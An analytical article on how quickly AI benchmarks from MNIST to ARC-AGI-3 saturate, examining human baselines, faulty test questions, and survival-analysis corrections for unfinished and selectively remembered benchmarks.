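A benchmark can also stop being useful because developers no longer report it, whether or not it still separates their models. Baack and colleagues recorded the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when announcing 139 model releases in 2025. Of these, 38.5% appeared in only one release, and 63.2% were used by only one developer. Few benchmarks were widely used, among them GPQA Diamond, LiveCodeBench and AIME 2025.

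This suggests that many benchmarks serve as public yardsticks very briefly, if at all. But the figures cover one calendar year and don't show when developers first or last used a benchmark. A benchmark that appeared in only one 2025 release might have been new in December, falling out of use in January, or relevant to only one unusual model.

The underlying dataset, *benchmarking cultures 25*, gives release dates for many of the benchmarks, such as November 2019 for ARC-AGI and May 2025 for ARC-AGI-2. A researcher could use these dates to calculate how old benchmarks were when developers highlighted them. Measuring how long developers keep using a benchmark would require the same records for several years.

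The two studies agree only in part. Both give reasons to doubt that a typical benchmark stays useful for comparing the leading models for long. Nearly half of the 60 no longer separated those models well by the index, and most of the 231 were not shared between developers in the first place. But the benchmarks that developers share most are not the ones with the widest gaps between models. LiveCodeBench and GPQA Diamond both have an index above 0.7 on the scores that Akhtar and colleagues collected, yet developers were still highlighting them widely in 2025. Akhtar and colleagues also found almost no correlation between how often a benchmark appeared in developers' reports and how saturated it was (0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match).

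The studies also cover largely different benchmarks. Even if the 231 included all 60 benchmarks in the saturation study, the other 171 would have no index from it.

Baack and colleagues argue that developers choose benchmarks largely to position their products in the market. If so, a developer may drop a test because its model did badly on it, or keep a saturated one because customers recognise the name. The date a benchmark last appeared in an announcement is therefore a poor substitute for the date it stopped separating the leading models.

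## Dated intervals for individual benchmarks, from MNIST to 2026

The compilations described so far contain curves, yearly scores or a single snapshot. To date a benchmark to the month, a researcher has to check the paper that introduced it, find out which people set the human baseline, and look for the first system that scored higher.

The table below gives the intervals for 19 benchmarks under the human-baseline rule. Each interval runs from the month the benchmark's paper, preprint or announcement appeared to the first publicly reported score above the human baseline, whoever reported it. If a benchmark has several baselines, the table uses the one researchers usually cite.

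| Benchmark | Released | Human baseline | First score above it | Interval | High score (date) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Nov 1998 | 0.2% error, an estimate | 2018 | About 20 years | 0.09% error (2020) |
| Switchboard | 1992; test set 2000 | 5.9% error, professional transcribers | Oct 2016, Microsoft | 24 years, or 16 from 2000 | 4.3% error (by 2022) |
| ImageNet, top-5 | Jun 2009; test set 2012 | 5.1% error, one trained annotator | Feb 2015, Microsoft | 68 months, or about 3 years from 2012 | 2.3% error (2017) |
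| SQuAD 1.1 | Jun 2016 | 82.3% exact match, crowdworkers | Jan 2018, Microsoft and Alibaba | 19 months | 90.6% (2021) |
| GLUE | Apr 2018 | 87.1, crowdworkers | Jun 2019, MT-DNN and XLNet | 14 months | 91.3 (2022) |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Jun 2018 | 89.5 F1, crowdworkers | Mar 2019, a BERT ensemble | 9 months | 93.2 (2021) |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 89.8, crowdworkers | Jan 2021, DeBERTa | 20 months | 91.3 (2022) |
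| HellaSwag | May 2019 | 95.6%, crowdworkers | Near miss in Mar 2023, GPT-4 | 46 months to the near miss | 95.3% (2023) |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Nov 2019 | 64.2%, crowdworkers | Dec 2024, o3 | 61 months | 87.5% (2024) |
| MMLU | Sep 2020 | 89.8%, estimate for experts | Dec 2023, Gemini Ultra | 39 months | 92.3% (2024) |
| MATH | Mar 2021 | 90%, Olympiad medallist | May 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 38 months | 99.2% on a subset (2025) |
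| HumanEval | Jul 2021 | None usable | – | – | Above 90% (2024) |
| GSM8K | Oct 2021 | None usable | – | – | About 97% (2024) |
| GPQA Diamond | Nov 2023 | 81.2%, expert validators | Dec 2024, o3 | 13 months | 96.3% (2026) |
| MMMU | Nov 2023 | 82.6%, medium expert | Apr 2025, o3 | 17 months | 88.2% (Feb 2026) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Aug 2024 | None stated | – | – | 80.9% (Feb 2026) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Jan 2025 | None usable | – | Open at the end of 2025 | 38.3% (2025) |
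| ARC-AGI-2 | Mar 2025 | 60%, average test-taker | By Feb 2026 | 11 months at most | 84.6% (Feb 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Jun 2025 | None usable | – | – | 98% (Sep 2026) |

The rule gives no interval for six of the 19 benchmarks, and five of those have no usable human baseline. Neither GSM8K nor HumanEval was released with a measured human score, so the human line for these two in Contextual AI's chart is probably an assumption. On FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, teams of mathematicians in a 2025 competition averaged 19% on a selection of the questions in four and a half hours. Some of the problems require days, so that score is weak evidence of what specialists could solve with enough time.

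GPT-4 scored 95.3% on HellaSwag in March 2023, 0.3 points below the human baseline, so its score doesn't quite mark the end of an interval. Voronoi's table gives 2023 as the year models matched the baseline, apparently counting a score just below it.

### Old names, newer test sets

Two of the long intervals, including Switchboard's, depend on what counts as the benchmark. Switchboard is a collection of telephone conversations from the early 1990s, but *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022) explains that researchers compare systems on recordings from an evaluation that the US standards agency NIST ran in 2000. If the benchmark is this fixed test set rather than the original collection, it lasted about 16 years, not 24, before a system beat human transcribers.

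*The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015) reports Switchboard error rates of 43% in 1995, 19.3% in 2000 and 8.0% for IBM's own system in 2015. The 1995 result must come from a different test with other recordings, since the later test did not exist yet.

ImageNet's start date is also in doubt. Its creators presented the image collection in 2009, but the human baseline was measured on test images from the 2012–2014 competitions, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). Counting from 2012 cuts the interval from 68 months to about three years. Of the three older benchmarks in the *Dynabench* chart, only MNIST has a clear start date.

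### A few annotators and a few errors

ImageNet's human baseline of 5.1% error comes from one person, who practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 test images, choosing up to five of 1,000 categories for each. A second annotator practised on only 100 images and got 12.0% of 258 test images wrong. The researchers also estimated an "optimistic" human error rate of 2.4% on 204 images, or about five images.

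The date when models surpassed human performance depends on which human error rate is used. The winner of the 2013 competition had an error rate of 11.7%, lower than the second annotator's. Microsoft's 4.94% in February 2015 was lower than the first annotator's, and the 2017 winner's 2.25% was lower than the optimistic estimate. Counted from the dataset's release in 2009, the intervals are 53, 68 and 97 months.

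The annotator's 5.1% error rate was measured on only 1,500 images, which gives a 95% margin of about 1.1 points either way, so the true rate could easily have been below Microsoft's 4.94%. Microsoft's next network, at 3.57% in December 2015, was clearly below that margin. Using that result would make the interval 78 months.

The main dispute about Switchboard was over how carefully people should transcribe. In October 2016, Microsoft researchers sent the recordings through the company's usual transcription process, in which one person transcribes and another corrects. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016) reports an error rate of 5.9% for this process and describes it as the rate for trained professionals doing their normal work. Microsoft's system reached 5.8%, a difference of roughly 21 words in a test of about 21,400.

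Five months later, Saon, Kurata and colleagues at IBM (2017) disputed the claim in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*. They had three people transcribe the same test and a fourth check their work. The first pass took 12 to 14 times as long as the recordings. After the check, the three transcripts had error rates of 5.6%, 5.2% and 5.1%.

Saon and colleagues used the best of three transcribers as the human baseline and concluded that their system, with an error rate of 5.5%, had not reached parity. The system did beat one of the transcribers, but it fell just short of their 5.3% average. Microsoft matched the best transcriber's 5.1% in August 2017, and a system from the company Capio reached 5.0% that December.

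With a third estimate of human error, 4%, the benchmark would remain unsaturated for much longer. *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017) calls this figure widely cited and the evidence on human error "somewhat murky". The 4% comes from different recordings, but very careful transcribers had error rates of 4.1% to 4.5% on another, similar test. The best published result on Switchboard in 2022 was 4.3%, still above the 4% estimate more than 21 years after the test.

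A low error rate on Switchboard is also weaker evidence of general ability than the comparison with people suggests. According to Saon and colleagues, 36 of the 40 speakers in the test also appear in the training data. On CallHome, a companion test of calls between friends and relatives, IBM's system had an error rate of 10.3%, compared with 6.8% for its best human transcriber.

MNIST's saturation date depends on whether a difference of three test images matters. The usual estimate of human error is 0.2%, or 20 of the 10,000 test images. In 2012, Cireşan and colleagues reported an error rate of 0.23%, or 23 images, and described it as near-human. If that counts as matching human performance, MNIST lasted a little over 13 years instead of about 20.

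### SQuAD and GLUE: baselines that changed or came late

SQuAD 1.1 scores answers in two ways. Exact match requires the same words as one of the reference answers, while F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words. On the leaderboard, human performance was 82.3% by exact match and 91.2% by F1. Systems from Microsoft and Alibaba passed the exact-match figure in January 2018, but none passed the F1 figure until September, when another Microsoft system scored 91.7%. The interval from release is therefore 19 months by exact match and 27 months by F1.

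The paper that introduced SQuAD in June 2016 gave a lower human F1 score, 86.8%. An ensemble of several models had scored 87.4% by November 2017. This may explain why models passed the human score in 2017 according to the AI Index, but in 2018 according to Voronoi.

The successor, SQuAD 2.0, is easier to date. In March 2019, nine months after the test came out, one ensemble passed the human scores for exact match and F1 at the same time. That is the shortest firmly dated interval in the table.

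GLUE came out in April 2018 without a human baseline. Nangia and Bowman published one in May 2019, after training crowdworkers on each of GLUE's tasks. They called their figure of 87.1 a conservative estimate of human performance. Models beat it within about a month.

The choice of start date helps to explain the conflicting claims about GLUE. Contextual AI says it was saturated within a year, but the interval is 14 months from the preprint and seven months from the November 2018 workshop where GLUE's creators presented it. In early 2019, nobody could have known whether models had reached human level on GLUE, because no human score had been published.

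SuperGLUE included a human baseline from the start. It lasted 20 months from the preprint, or about 13 from the conference presentation in December 2019. Both intervals are longer than GLUE's.

### Experts, students and crowdworkers

On tests of knowledge, it matters even more which people are tested. "Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding", the paper that introduced MMLU, gives two human figures. Crowdworkers without special training scored 34.5%, and GPT-3 scored 43.9% in the same paper, so by that baseline the interval is zero. The usual figure, 89.8%, is an estimate for experts in every subject at once, based on high exam scores where they were available and guesses where they weren't.

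Gemini Ultra narrowly passed the 89.8% baseline in December 2023, with 90.0%, but Google had the model produce 32 chains of reasoning for each question. With the usual prompt of five worked examples, it scored 83.7%. OpenAI's o1 clearly passed the baseline in September 2024, with 92.3%. (The AI Index credits that score to o1-preview, which scored 90.8%.) The interval is therefore 39 months if Gemini Ultra's 90.0% counts, and at most 48 if it doesn't.

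Our World in Data's *Highest MMLU score achieved by an AI model, by country of origin* (2026) plots each new record on MMLU, using data from Epoch AI. It makes dates easy to find, but it combines models that were given example questions first with models that were not.

MATH also has two human baselines. A computer science graduate student who did not especially like mathematics scored 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%. Google's Minerva passed the student's score in June 2022 with 50.3%, 15 months after the benchmark's release. A version of Gemini 1.5 Pro specialised for mathematics passed the medallist's score in May 2024, 38 months after release, by choosing among 256 attempts at each problem.

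Both human scores are based on only 20 problems, so the medallist got 18 right. One more correct answer would have raised the baseline to 95%. OpenAI's o1, which scored 94.8% on a 500-problem subset in September 2024, would have fallen just short. DeepSeek-R1 would have passed the baseline in January 2025, which could have lengthened the interval to saturation by eight months.

#### GPQA Diamond

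GPQA has several expert scores, and people often cite the wrong one for GPQA Diamond. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that experts scored 65% on the full set of 448 questions, or 74% discounting mistakes they later recognised. Skilled non-experts scored 34%, even with web access and more than half an hour per question. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, for example, puts the 65% next to a description of the 198 Diamond questions, on which experts scored higher.

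The same experts' answers decided which questions were in the Diamond subset, which tends to inflate their score of 81.2%. The selection rule must have been looser than *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* implies, because if both experts had needed to answer every chosen question correctly at the first attempt, their score would be 100%.

In 2024, OpenAI recruited a separate group of experts, who scored 69.7% on Diamond. *GPQA Diamond* (2026), on insidejob.pages.dev, gives this figure for people with PhDs. These experts did not help choose the questions, so their score is arguably the fairer baseline. OpenAI's o1 beat it in September 2024 with about 78%, and o3 beat the original validators' score three months later. The interval is therefore 10 months using the OpenAI group's score and 13 months using the validators'.

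The date given for o3's score is when OpenAI announced it, but OpenAI did not release the model until April 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released in March 2025, scored 84%, so the first generally available model to beat 81.2% in a single attempt appeared about 16 months after the benchmark's release.

#### MMMU

On MMMU, the weakest expert scored 76.2%, the medium expert 82.6% and the best 88.6%. Models passed the weakest expert 10 months after the benchmark's release, when o1 scored 78.2%. OpenAI reported 82.9% for o3 in April 2025, which would mean that models passed the medium expert after 17 months.

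But the independent tester Vals AI, whose results Stanford HAI uses, measured 80.4% for o3. In its tests, the first model to score above 82.6% was GPT-5.1 in November 2025, 24 months after the benchmark's release. The 2.5-point difference between the two o3 scores changes that date by seven months.

### Which intervals hold

The next table gives the interval for each alternative baseline. It leaves out MMLU's crowdworker baseline because models had already beaten it when the test was released.

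| Benchmark | Human baseline | First better score | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, from 2009 | 12.0% error | Nov 2013 | 53 months |
| | 5.1% error | Feb 2015 | 68 months |
| | 2.4% error | Jul 2017 | 97 months |
| Switchboard, from 2000 | 5.9% error | Oct 2016 | About 16 years |
| | 5.1% error | Dec 2017 | About 17 years |
| | 4% error | Not by 2022 | More than 21 years |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 86.8% F1 | By Nov 2017 | 17 months |
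| | 82.3% exact match | Jan 2018 | 19 months |
| | 91.2% F1 | Sep 2018 | 27 months |
| MATH | 40% | Jun 2022 | 15 months |
| | 90% | May 2024 | 38 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 69.7% | Sep 2024 | 10 months |
| | 81.2% | Dec 2024 | 13 months |
| MMMU | 76.2% | Sep 2024 | 10 months |
| | 82.6% | Apr 2025 | 17 months |
| | 88.6% | Not by Feb 2026 | More than 26 months |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | Dec 2024 | 61 months |
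| | 85% | Dec 2024 | 61 months |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 60% | By Feb 2026 | 11 months at most |
| | 100% | Not by Feb 2026 | More than 10 months |

The intervals for GPQA Diamond and SQuAD 2.0 vary by no more than a few months across all reasonable baselines. The interval for ARC-AGI-1 is almost as stable. Crowdworkers averaged 64.2% on its public evaluation set, and the organisers of a prize competition set a target of 85%. o3 passed both marks in December 2024, though it needed far more computing power to pass the second. It did not reach the 97% and 98% scored by two people whom the organisers tested.

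The average test-taker scored 60% on ARC-AGI-2, but at least two people solved each puzzle, so a panel of people would score 100%. The interval from release to saturation is under a year if the standard is the average score, but it was still open in February 2026 if the standard is the panel's score.

GLUE and SuperGLUE each have only one published human baseline, so nobody has really tested how stable their intervals are. Both baselines come from crowdworkers, and a panel of linguists would probably have scored higher. Prompting makes MMLU's interval uncertain by about nine months.

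The other intervals change with the choice of human baseline. The interval for MATH more than doubles when the baseline is the medallist instead of the student, and the one for MMMU ranges from 10 months to more than two years. ImageNet's varies by almost four years. Switchboard's varies by only about a year between the two measurements on its own recordings, which is small for such a long interval, but it would have no end date under the 4% estimate.

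### What "2% to 42% invalid" means

Faulty questions matter as well as the baseline, because they lower the highest achievable score on a benchmark. The 2026 AI Index gives figures of 2% to 42% for invalid questions, citing *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025). These figures are not error rates for whole tests, and they do not seem to be percentages.

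Truong and colleagues collected the answers of 40 to 90 language models to each benchmark and looked for odd patterns, so that they could find faulty questions without reading thousands of them. Models that do well on the rest of the test should usually do better on a sound question. If strong models tend to fail a question that weak ones get right, the answer key may be wrong.

The researchers ranked the questions by how suspicious their patterns were, and experts inspected the top 50 for each benchmark. Precision@50 is the share that the experts confirmed as invalid. Each question counts for 2%, so odd percentages such as the 9%, 23% and 31% on the AI Index's chart are impossible. In a post about the study, Stanford AI Lab explains that the labels on the original chart are the numbers of invalid questions. The AI Index appears to have added percentage signs to them. GSM8K's 42 would then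 be 42 out of 50, or 84%, which matches the highest precision that Truong and colleagues report.

The table restores the percentages and adds the minimum share of all questions that are invalid, calculated by assuming that every question outside the top 50 is valid.

| Benchmark | Invalid among the 50 | Precision@50 | Questions in the set | Invalid share, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU high-school mathematics | 2 | 4% | 271 | 0.7% |
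| OpenBookQA | 2 | 4% | 500 | 0.4% |
| MMLU clinical knowledge | 6 | 12% | 252 | 2.4% |
| MMLU professional medicine | 6 | 12% | 261 | 2.3% |
| AIR-Bench | 9 | 18% | 5,693 | 0.2% |
| MedQA | 23 | 46% | 998 | 2.3% |
| ThaiExam | 26 | 52% | 560 | 4.6% |
| MMLU, five other subjects | 31 | 62% | 565 | 5.5% |
| GSM8K | 42 | 84% | 997 | 4.2% |

The experts confirmed 147 of 450 flagged questions across all nine benchmarks, a precision of 33%. A Stanford HAI news article gives the precision across all nine as 84%, but that figure is for GSM8K alone.

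For GSM8K, a fuller estimate exists. Other researchers had already labelled 88 of the 997 questions as ambiguous or wrongly keyed, which is 8.8%, and the expert working with Truong and colleagues found 16 more invalid ones. (Both the paper and the lab's post also give the error rate as about 5%, which does not fit 88 out of 997.)

Some faults are in the scoring program rather than the question. In one GSM8K problem, the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". Truong and colleagues checked the first 100 GSM8K questions and found about 30 invalid, 28 of them because of grading problems. Such faults lower the highest possible score only for people who use that grader.

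Revising a benchmark's questions can change model rankings substantially once scores are high. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last on GSM8K before researchers revised the questions and second from the top afterwards. Gaps between the leading models' scores can therefore mostly reflect how they write their answers rather than differences in ability.

### Scores near or above the supposed ceiling

MMLU's answer key has an error rate of about 6.7%, according to *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of how models explain their answers. A model that was always right would therefore score about 93%. The human baseline is 89.8%, so under the human-baseline rule, MMLU's interval ends when models have only about three and a half points left to gain.

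Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled ImageNet's validation images in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. They found that a third of the images show objects from more than one category, 3.8% show no object from any category, and about 12% of the original labels were wrong. A system that always named the right object would therefore match the original labels at most about 88% of the time, yet the best systems had reached 91% by 2021.

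Some of the progress above 88% must come from systems reproducing errors in the labels. They can do this because people labelled the training and test images in the same way, so a system can learn that a certain kind of dog is usually given the wrong name.

These accuracy figures are top-1 scores. Our World in Data's *ImageNet* (2024) also plots top-1 accuracy, with data to July 2024. The 5.1% human error rate is a top-5 figure, so a line at 94.9% on that chart would not be a valid human baseline.

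GPQA Diamond may be another case. Epoch AI estimated that about 8% of its 198 questions, or 16, could be invalid, according to labindex.pages.dev. But Artificial Analysis measured 96.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, or only about seven wrong answers. Either the estimate was too high or the model's answers matched the key on at least nine invalid questions.

Whether SWE-bench Verified counts as saturated depends on the highest achievable score. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024 and recommended a replacement 18 months later, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). According to the Chinese version, *为何 SWE-bench Verified 已无法衡量前沿编程能力* (2026), the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI examined the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these tasks had tests that rejected working solutions.

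Multiplied together, those shares come to about 16.4% of the benchmark (0.276 × 0.594). If no model could pass any of the faulty tasks, the ceiling would be about 83.6%, and the fixed-share rule would set the saturation threshold at 95% of that, or 79.4%. Models had reached that score by February 2026, within 18 months of release. With a ceiling of 100%, the threshold would be 95%, and the benchmark would not yet have been saturated. Models may be able to score above the 83.6% ceiling, though, because OpenAI also found that they had seen some of the tasks and solutions in training, and a model that remembers the expected fix can pass a faulty test.

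The highest achievable score on Humanity's Last Exam is still unclear. Reviewers for *HLE-Verified* (2026) checked the items that had failed a first round of verification and found more faults in the answers and explanations than in the questions. A wrong answer is worse for a leaderboard than an awkward question because it penalises models that answer correctly.

### Epoch AI's data and the dates of 2026

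Epoch AI is the best source for recent dates. Its data are free to reuse, and the *AI Benchmarking Hub* comes with an example script that tracks the best model on a benchmark over time. The index Epoch AI builds from the hub covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models, but it starts in 2023, so it doesn't help with MNIST or GLUE.

Epoch AI runs some tests itself, including GPQA Diamond and FrontierMath, so developers don't choose the prompts. It reports a standard error of 2 to 3 percentage points for GPQA, so a model that crosses a threshold by a point or less may have done so by chance. Its scoring also gives no credit for a correct answer in the wrong format, and Epoch AI notes that some models score below random guessing for this reason. The recorded crossing could therefore come one or two models late.

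In May 2026, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) declared tests obsolete if they had text-only questions, easily graded answers and tasks that experts can do in a few hours. The essay describes GPQA as "clearly saturated" but praises how long it lasted. By September, Vals AI had archived its page *GPQA Diamond* (2026) because it had stopped running the test on new models. The best score on the page was 95.45%.

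Models passed the human baseline on GPQA Diamond 13 months after its release, but researchers still found the test worth running for more than a year after that. Epoch AI called it saturated 30 months after release, and Vals AI stopped using it after at most 34 months.

FrontierMath shows how much revising a benchmark can change its dates. According to systems-analysis.ru, Epoch AI completed the first 300 problems in February 2025 and 50 harder ones, called Tier 4, at the end of June. In June 2026 it released a second version after finding errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that the group corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Of the 50 Tier 4 problems, 19 needed correction or removal.

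These errors also change how earlier results look. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the models of the time could together solve less than 70% of FrontierMath, even with unlimited attempts. Some of the remaining problems may have been faulty rather than hard.

By 12 September 2026, AI systems had solved every FrontierMath Tier 4 problem at least once, and Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated, as the Chinese outlet 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% for that model, which would be 42 of the 43 remaining problems. Tier 4 had lasted a little over 14 months from its completion, and the corrected version had lasted three months.

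OpenAI also reports 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, the successor to ARC-AGI-2. The full test came out in March 2026, so it went from release to saturation in about six months, unlike the examples in the AI Index.

On some newer benchmarks, the interval will not end when a system outperforms people. The Epoch AI essay recommends optimisation tasks, such as making a numerical program run faster, where a system can keep improving after it beats the human result. It also recommends unsolved mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. The human baseline on those problems is zero, so the first correct solution exceeds it.

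## Whether the shortening survives selection and unfinished benchmarks

Sorting the dated intervals by release period is a way to check whether newer benchmarks saturate sooner. The previous section's table has 13 completed intervals under the human-baseline rule, and ARC-AGI-3 adds a fourteenth. ARC-AGI-3 requires an AI system to work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people need. About six months after the test came out, GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a post by ARC Prize, which runs the test.

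| Released | Completed intervals (months) | Median (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2015 | ImageNet 68, MNIST about 240, Switchboard about 288 | 240 |
| 2015–2019 | SQuAD 2.0 9, GLUE 14, SQuAD 1.1 19, SuperGLUE 20, ARC-AGI-1 61 | 19 |
| From 2020 | ARC-AGI-3 6, ARC-AGI-2 11 at most, GPQA Diamond 13, MMMU 17, MATH 38, MMLU 39 | 15 |

The median falls from 20 years to 19 months between the first two groups, and then by only four more months. The first drop is unlikely to be due to chance. If the 14 intervals were randomly assigned to the benchmarks, the three oldest benchmarks would have a 1 in 364 chance of getting the three longest intervals.

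The second drop could easily be chance. Pairing each benchmark from 2015–2019 with each one from 2020 or later gives 30 pairs, and the older benchmark lasted longer in 18 of them. If release period made no difference, an imbalance at least that large would occur about two-thirds of the time.

Without MNIST and Switchboard, the oldest group contains only ImageNet. Counting from 2009, ImageNet lasted 68 months, longer than any of the newer benchmarks. Counting from 2012, when the test images behind the human baseline first came into use, it lasted about three years, less than ARC-AGI-1, MMLU or MATH. The evidence for a large drop in lifespan therefore comes almost entirely from MNIST and Switchboard, two tests from the 1990s.

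The shortening remains when the dates are rounded to calendar years, with medians of 20, 2 and 1.5 years. But rounding makes the newest intervals nearly meaningless, since it reduces ARC-AGI-3's to zero years.

Within the period since 2015, intervals may have become longer before they became shorter again. The three benchmarks from 2016–2018 lasted 9 to 19 months, those from 2019–2021 lasted 20 to 61 months, and those from 2023 or later lasted 6 to 17 months. HellaSwag, from 2019, fits the middle group, because models had not passed its human baseline after 46 months. Contextual AI plausibly explains the longer intervals by saying that the quick saturation of GLUE and SuperGLUE led researchers to build much harder tests. However, patterns like this can appear by chance when someone chooses the boundaries between periods after seeing the results.

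### How unfinished benchmarks create a false trend

The completed intervals in the newest group are also skewed toward short ones, and more careful dating can't fix that. A benchmark from 2024 can have a completed interval only if it saturated quickly, because not enough time has passed for a long one.

Suppose a benchmark's lifetime is equally likely to be any whole number of years from 1 to 10, whatever year it comes out. Ten years after release, all the benchmarks from a given year have saturated, and their average lifetime is 5.5 years. Three years after release, only those with lifetimes of one, two or three years have saturated, and their average lifetime is two years. The table shows what a researcher would find at the end of 2025 by averaging only the saturated benchmarks.

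| Released at the end of | Years observed | Share saturated | Average lifetime of saturated benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 10 | 100% | 5.5 years |
| 2018 | 7 | 70% | 4 years |
| 2020 | 5 | 50% | 3 years |
| 2022 | 3 | 30% | 2 years |
| 2024 | 1 | 10% | 1 year |

Nothing about the benchmarks has changed. Their average lifetime seems to fall from 5.5 years to one year only because the average excludes unfinished benchmarks.

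The real intervals have similar limits. In early December 2026, GPQA Diamond and MMMU were 37 months old, ARC-AGI-2 was 20 months old and ARC-AGI-3 was about eight months old. However hard they were, none was old enough to have matched MMLU's 39 months.

One simple correction is to compare benchmarks at the same age. Of the six benchmarks from 2015–2019, including HellaSwag, models passed the human baseline on four (67%) within 24 months of release. Of the four from 2020–2024, they passed it on two (50%). ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 are too new to include. If benchmarks were saturating sooner, the later share should be higher, not lower, but one more pass in the later group would reverse the order.

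Deveci and Ataman found that nearly all the benchmarks in their collection on which no model had reached 80% were recent, and they took this as a sign of rapid saturation. But the same pattern would appear even if benchmark lifetimes had never changed. In the example above, 90% of one-year-old benchmarks are unsaturated, compared with none of the ten-year-old ones.

### The Kaplan–Meier estimate

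The Kaplan–Meier estimator uses unfinished cases without guessing when they will end. It estimates *S*(*t*), the share of benchmarks still unsaturated at age *t*:

*S*(*t*) = the product of (1 − *d*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ) over every age *t*ᵢ up to *t* at which a benchmark saturated

Here *d*ᵢ is the number of benchmarks that saturated at age *t*ᵢ, and *n*ᵢ is the number that researchers were still following at that age and that had not saturated earlier. *On the Prevalence, Evolution, and Impact of Code Smells in Simulation Modelling* (2024) uses the same formula to estimate how long signs of poor design survive in software.

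In an example with five benchmarks, three saturate after one, two and four years. The other two are still unsaturated when last observed, at three and five years.

| Age | Event | Benchmarks still followed | Calculation | Share unsaturated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | One saturates | 5 | 1 × 4/5 | 80% |
| 2 years | One saturates | 4 | 0.8 × 3/4 | 60% |
| 3 years | Observation of one ends | 3 | No change | 60% |
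| 4 years | One saturates | 2 | 0.6 × 1/2 | 30% |
| 5 years | Observation of one ends | 1 | No change | 30% |

The median lifetime is the first age at which the share is 50% or less, which here is four years. The benchmark last seen at three years counts in the first two steps because it had survived that long, then drops out of the calculation.

Leaving out the two unsaturated benchmarks would give lifetimes of one, two and four years, with a median of only two. Assuming they saturated when observation ended would give a median of three, which is also too low. *Code Lifespan Survival Analysis (CLSA)* (2026), a study of how long lines of source code last, warns against this second mistake because treating every line as deleted severely underestimates survival.

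The method assumes that benchmarks that researchers stop following would have lasted about as long as those they keep following. This is reasonable if the data end on a certain date, but less reasonable if developers stop running a test because scores are already high. HellaSwag was 0.3 points from its human baseline when its record ended, so it was probably closer to saturation than a typical benchmark of its age.

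### Applying it to the real benchmarks

If HellaSwag is counted as still unsaturated at 46 months, the Kaplan–Meier median is 19 months for benchmarks from 2015–2019 and 13 months for those from 2020 or later. The ordinary median for the later group was 15 months because it averages the third and fourth of six values, while the Kaplan–Meier median takes the third. The median for all 12 benchmarks since 2015 is 17 months.

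The medians are very uncertain. With six benchmarks, the true median is outside their range only if all six are on the same side of it, which has a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. The range from shortest to longest is therefore a 97% confidence interval for the median. It runs from 9 to at least 61 months for the older group and from 6 to 39 months for the newer one. For all 12 together, the same reasoning gives a 96% interval from 11 to 39 months.

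These calculations treat the benchmarks as a random sample, though they aren't one, and can't detect a modest change in lifetimes. The log-rank test, which the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) describes, is the usual way to compare two Kaplan–Meier curves. To have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of lifetimes, it needs about 65 saturated benchmarks, divided evenly between the two periods. Detecting a fall to one third takes about 26, and the table has 11 since 2015.

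The choice of human baseline matters even more. The next table repeats the calculation with the lowest and highest baselines from the previous section.

| Human baseline | Median, 2015–2019 | Median, from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 17 months | 10 months |
| Usual | 19 months | 13 months |
| Highest | 20 months | 38 months |

Newer benchmarks seem to saturate sooner than older ones with the lowest baselines, but they last nearly twice as long with the highest. This is because, with the highest baselines, MMMU and ARC-AGI-2 count as not yet saturated at their last dated scores, from February 2026.

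ARC-AGI-3 also counts as open in that row, because its result depends on how the model was run. ARC Prize reports 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra in a setup that preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests. In the standard setup, where the model could carry forward only its own notes, the best score was 62.7%.

The 38-month figure is uncertain because only two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, were still being followed at that age. But if a defensible change of baseline can reverse the trend, the data can't establish a trend since 2015.

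Kaplan–Meier also made little difference here because HellaSwag is the only open benchmark in the sample under the usual baselines. The sample omits others, such as OSWorld, on which models were still below the human baseline in the 2026 AI Index, and no estimator can correct for those omissions.

### Which benchmarks people remember

People still know MNIST and Switchboard partly because researchers used them for so long. A speech test from 1992 that systems mastered in 18 months would have had little chance of appearing on a chart in 2021.

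This kind of selection can also create a trend. Suppose ten tests came out in 1995 and lasted one, two, three and so on up to ten years, for an average of 5.5 years. Suppose also that people later remember only the five that lasted at least six years, which average eight. A chart comparing those five with all the tests from a recent year would seem to show benchmarks saturating faster, even if lifetimes had never changed.

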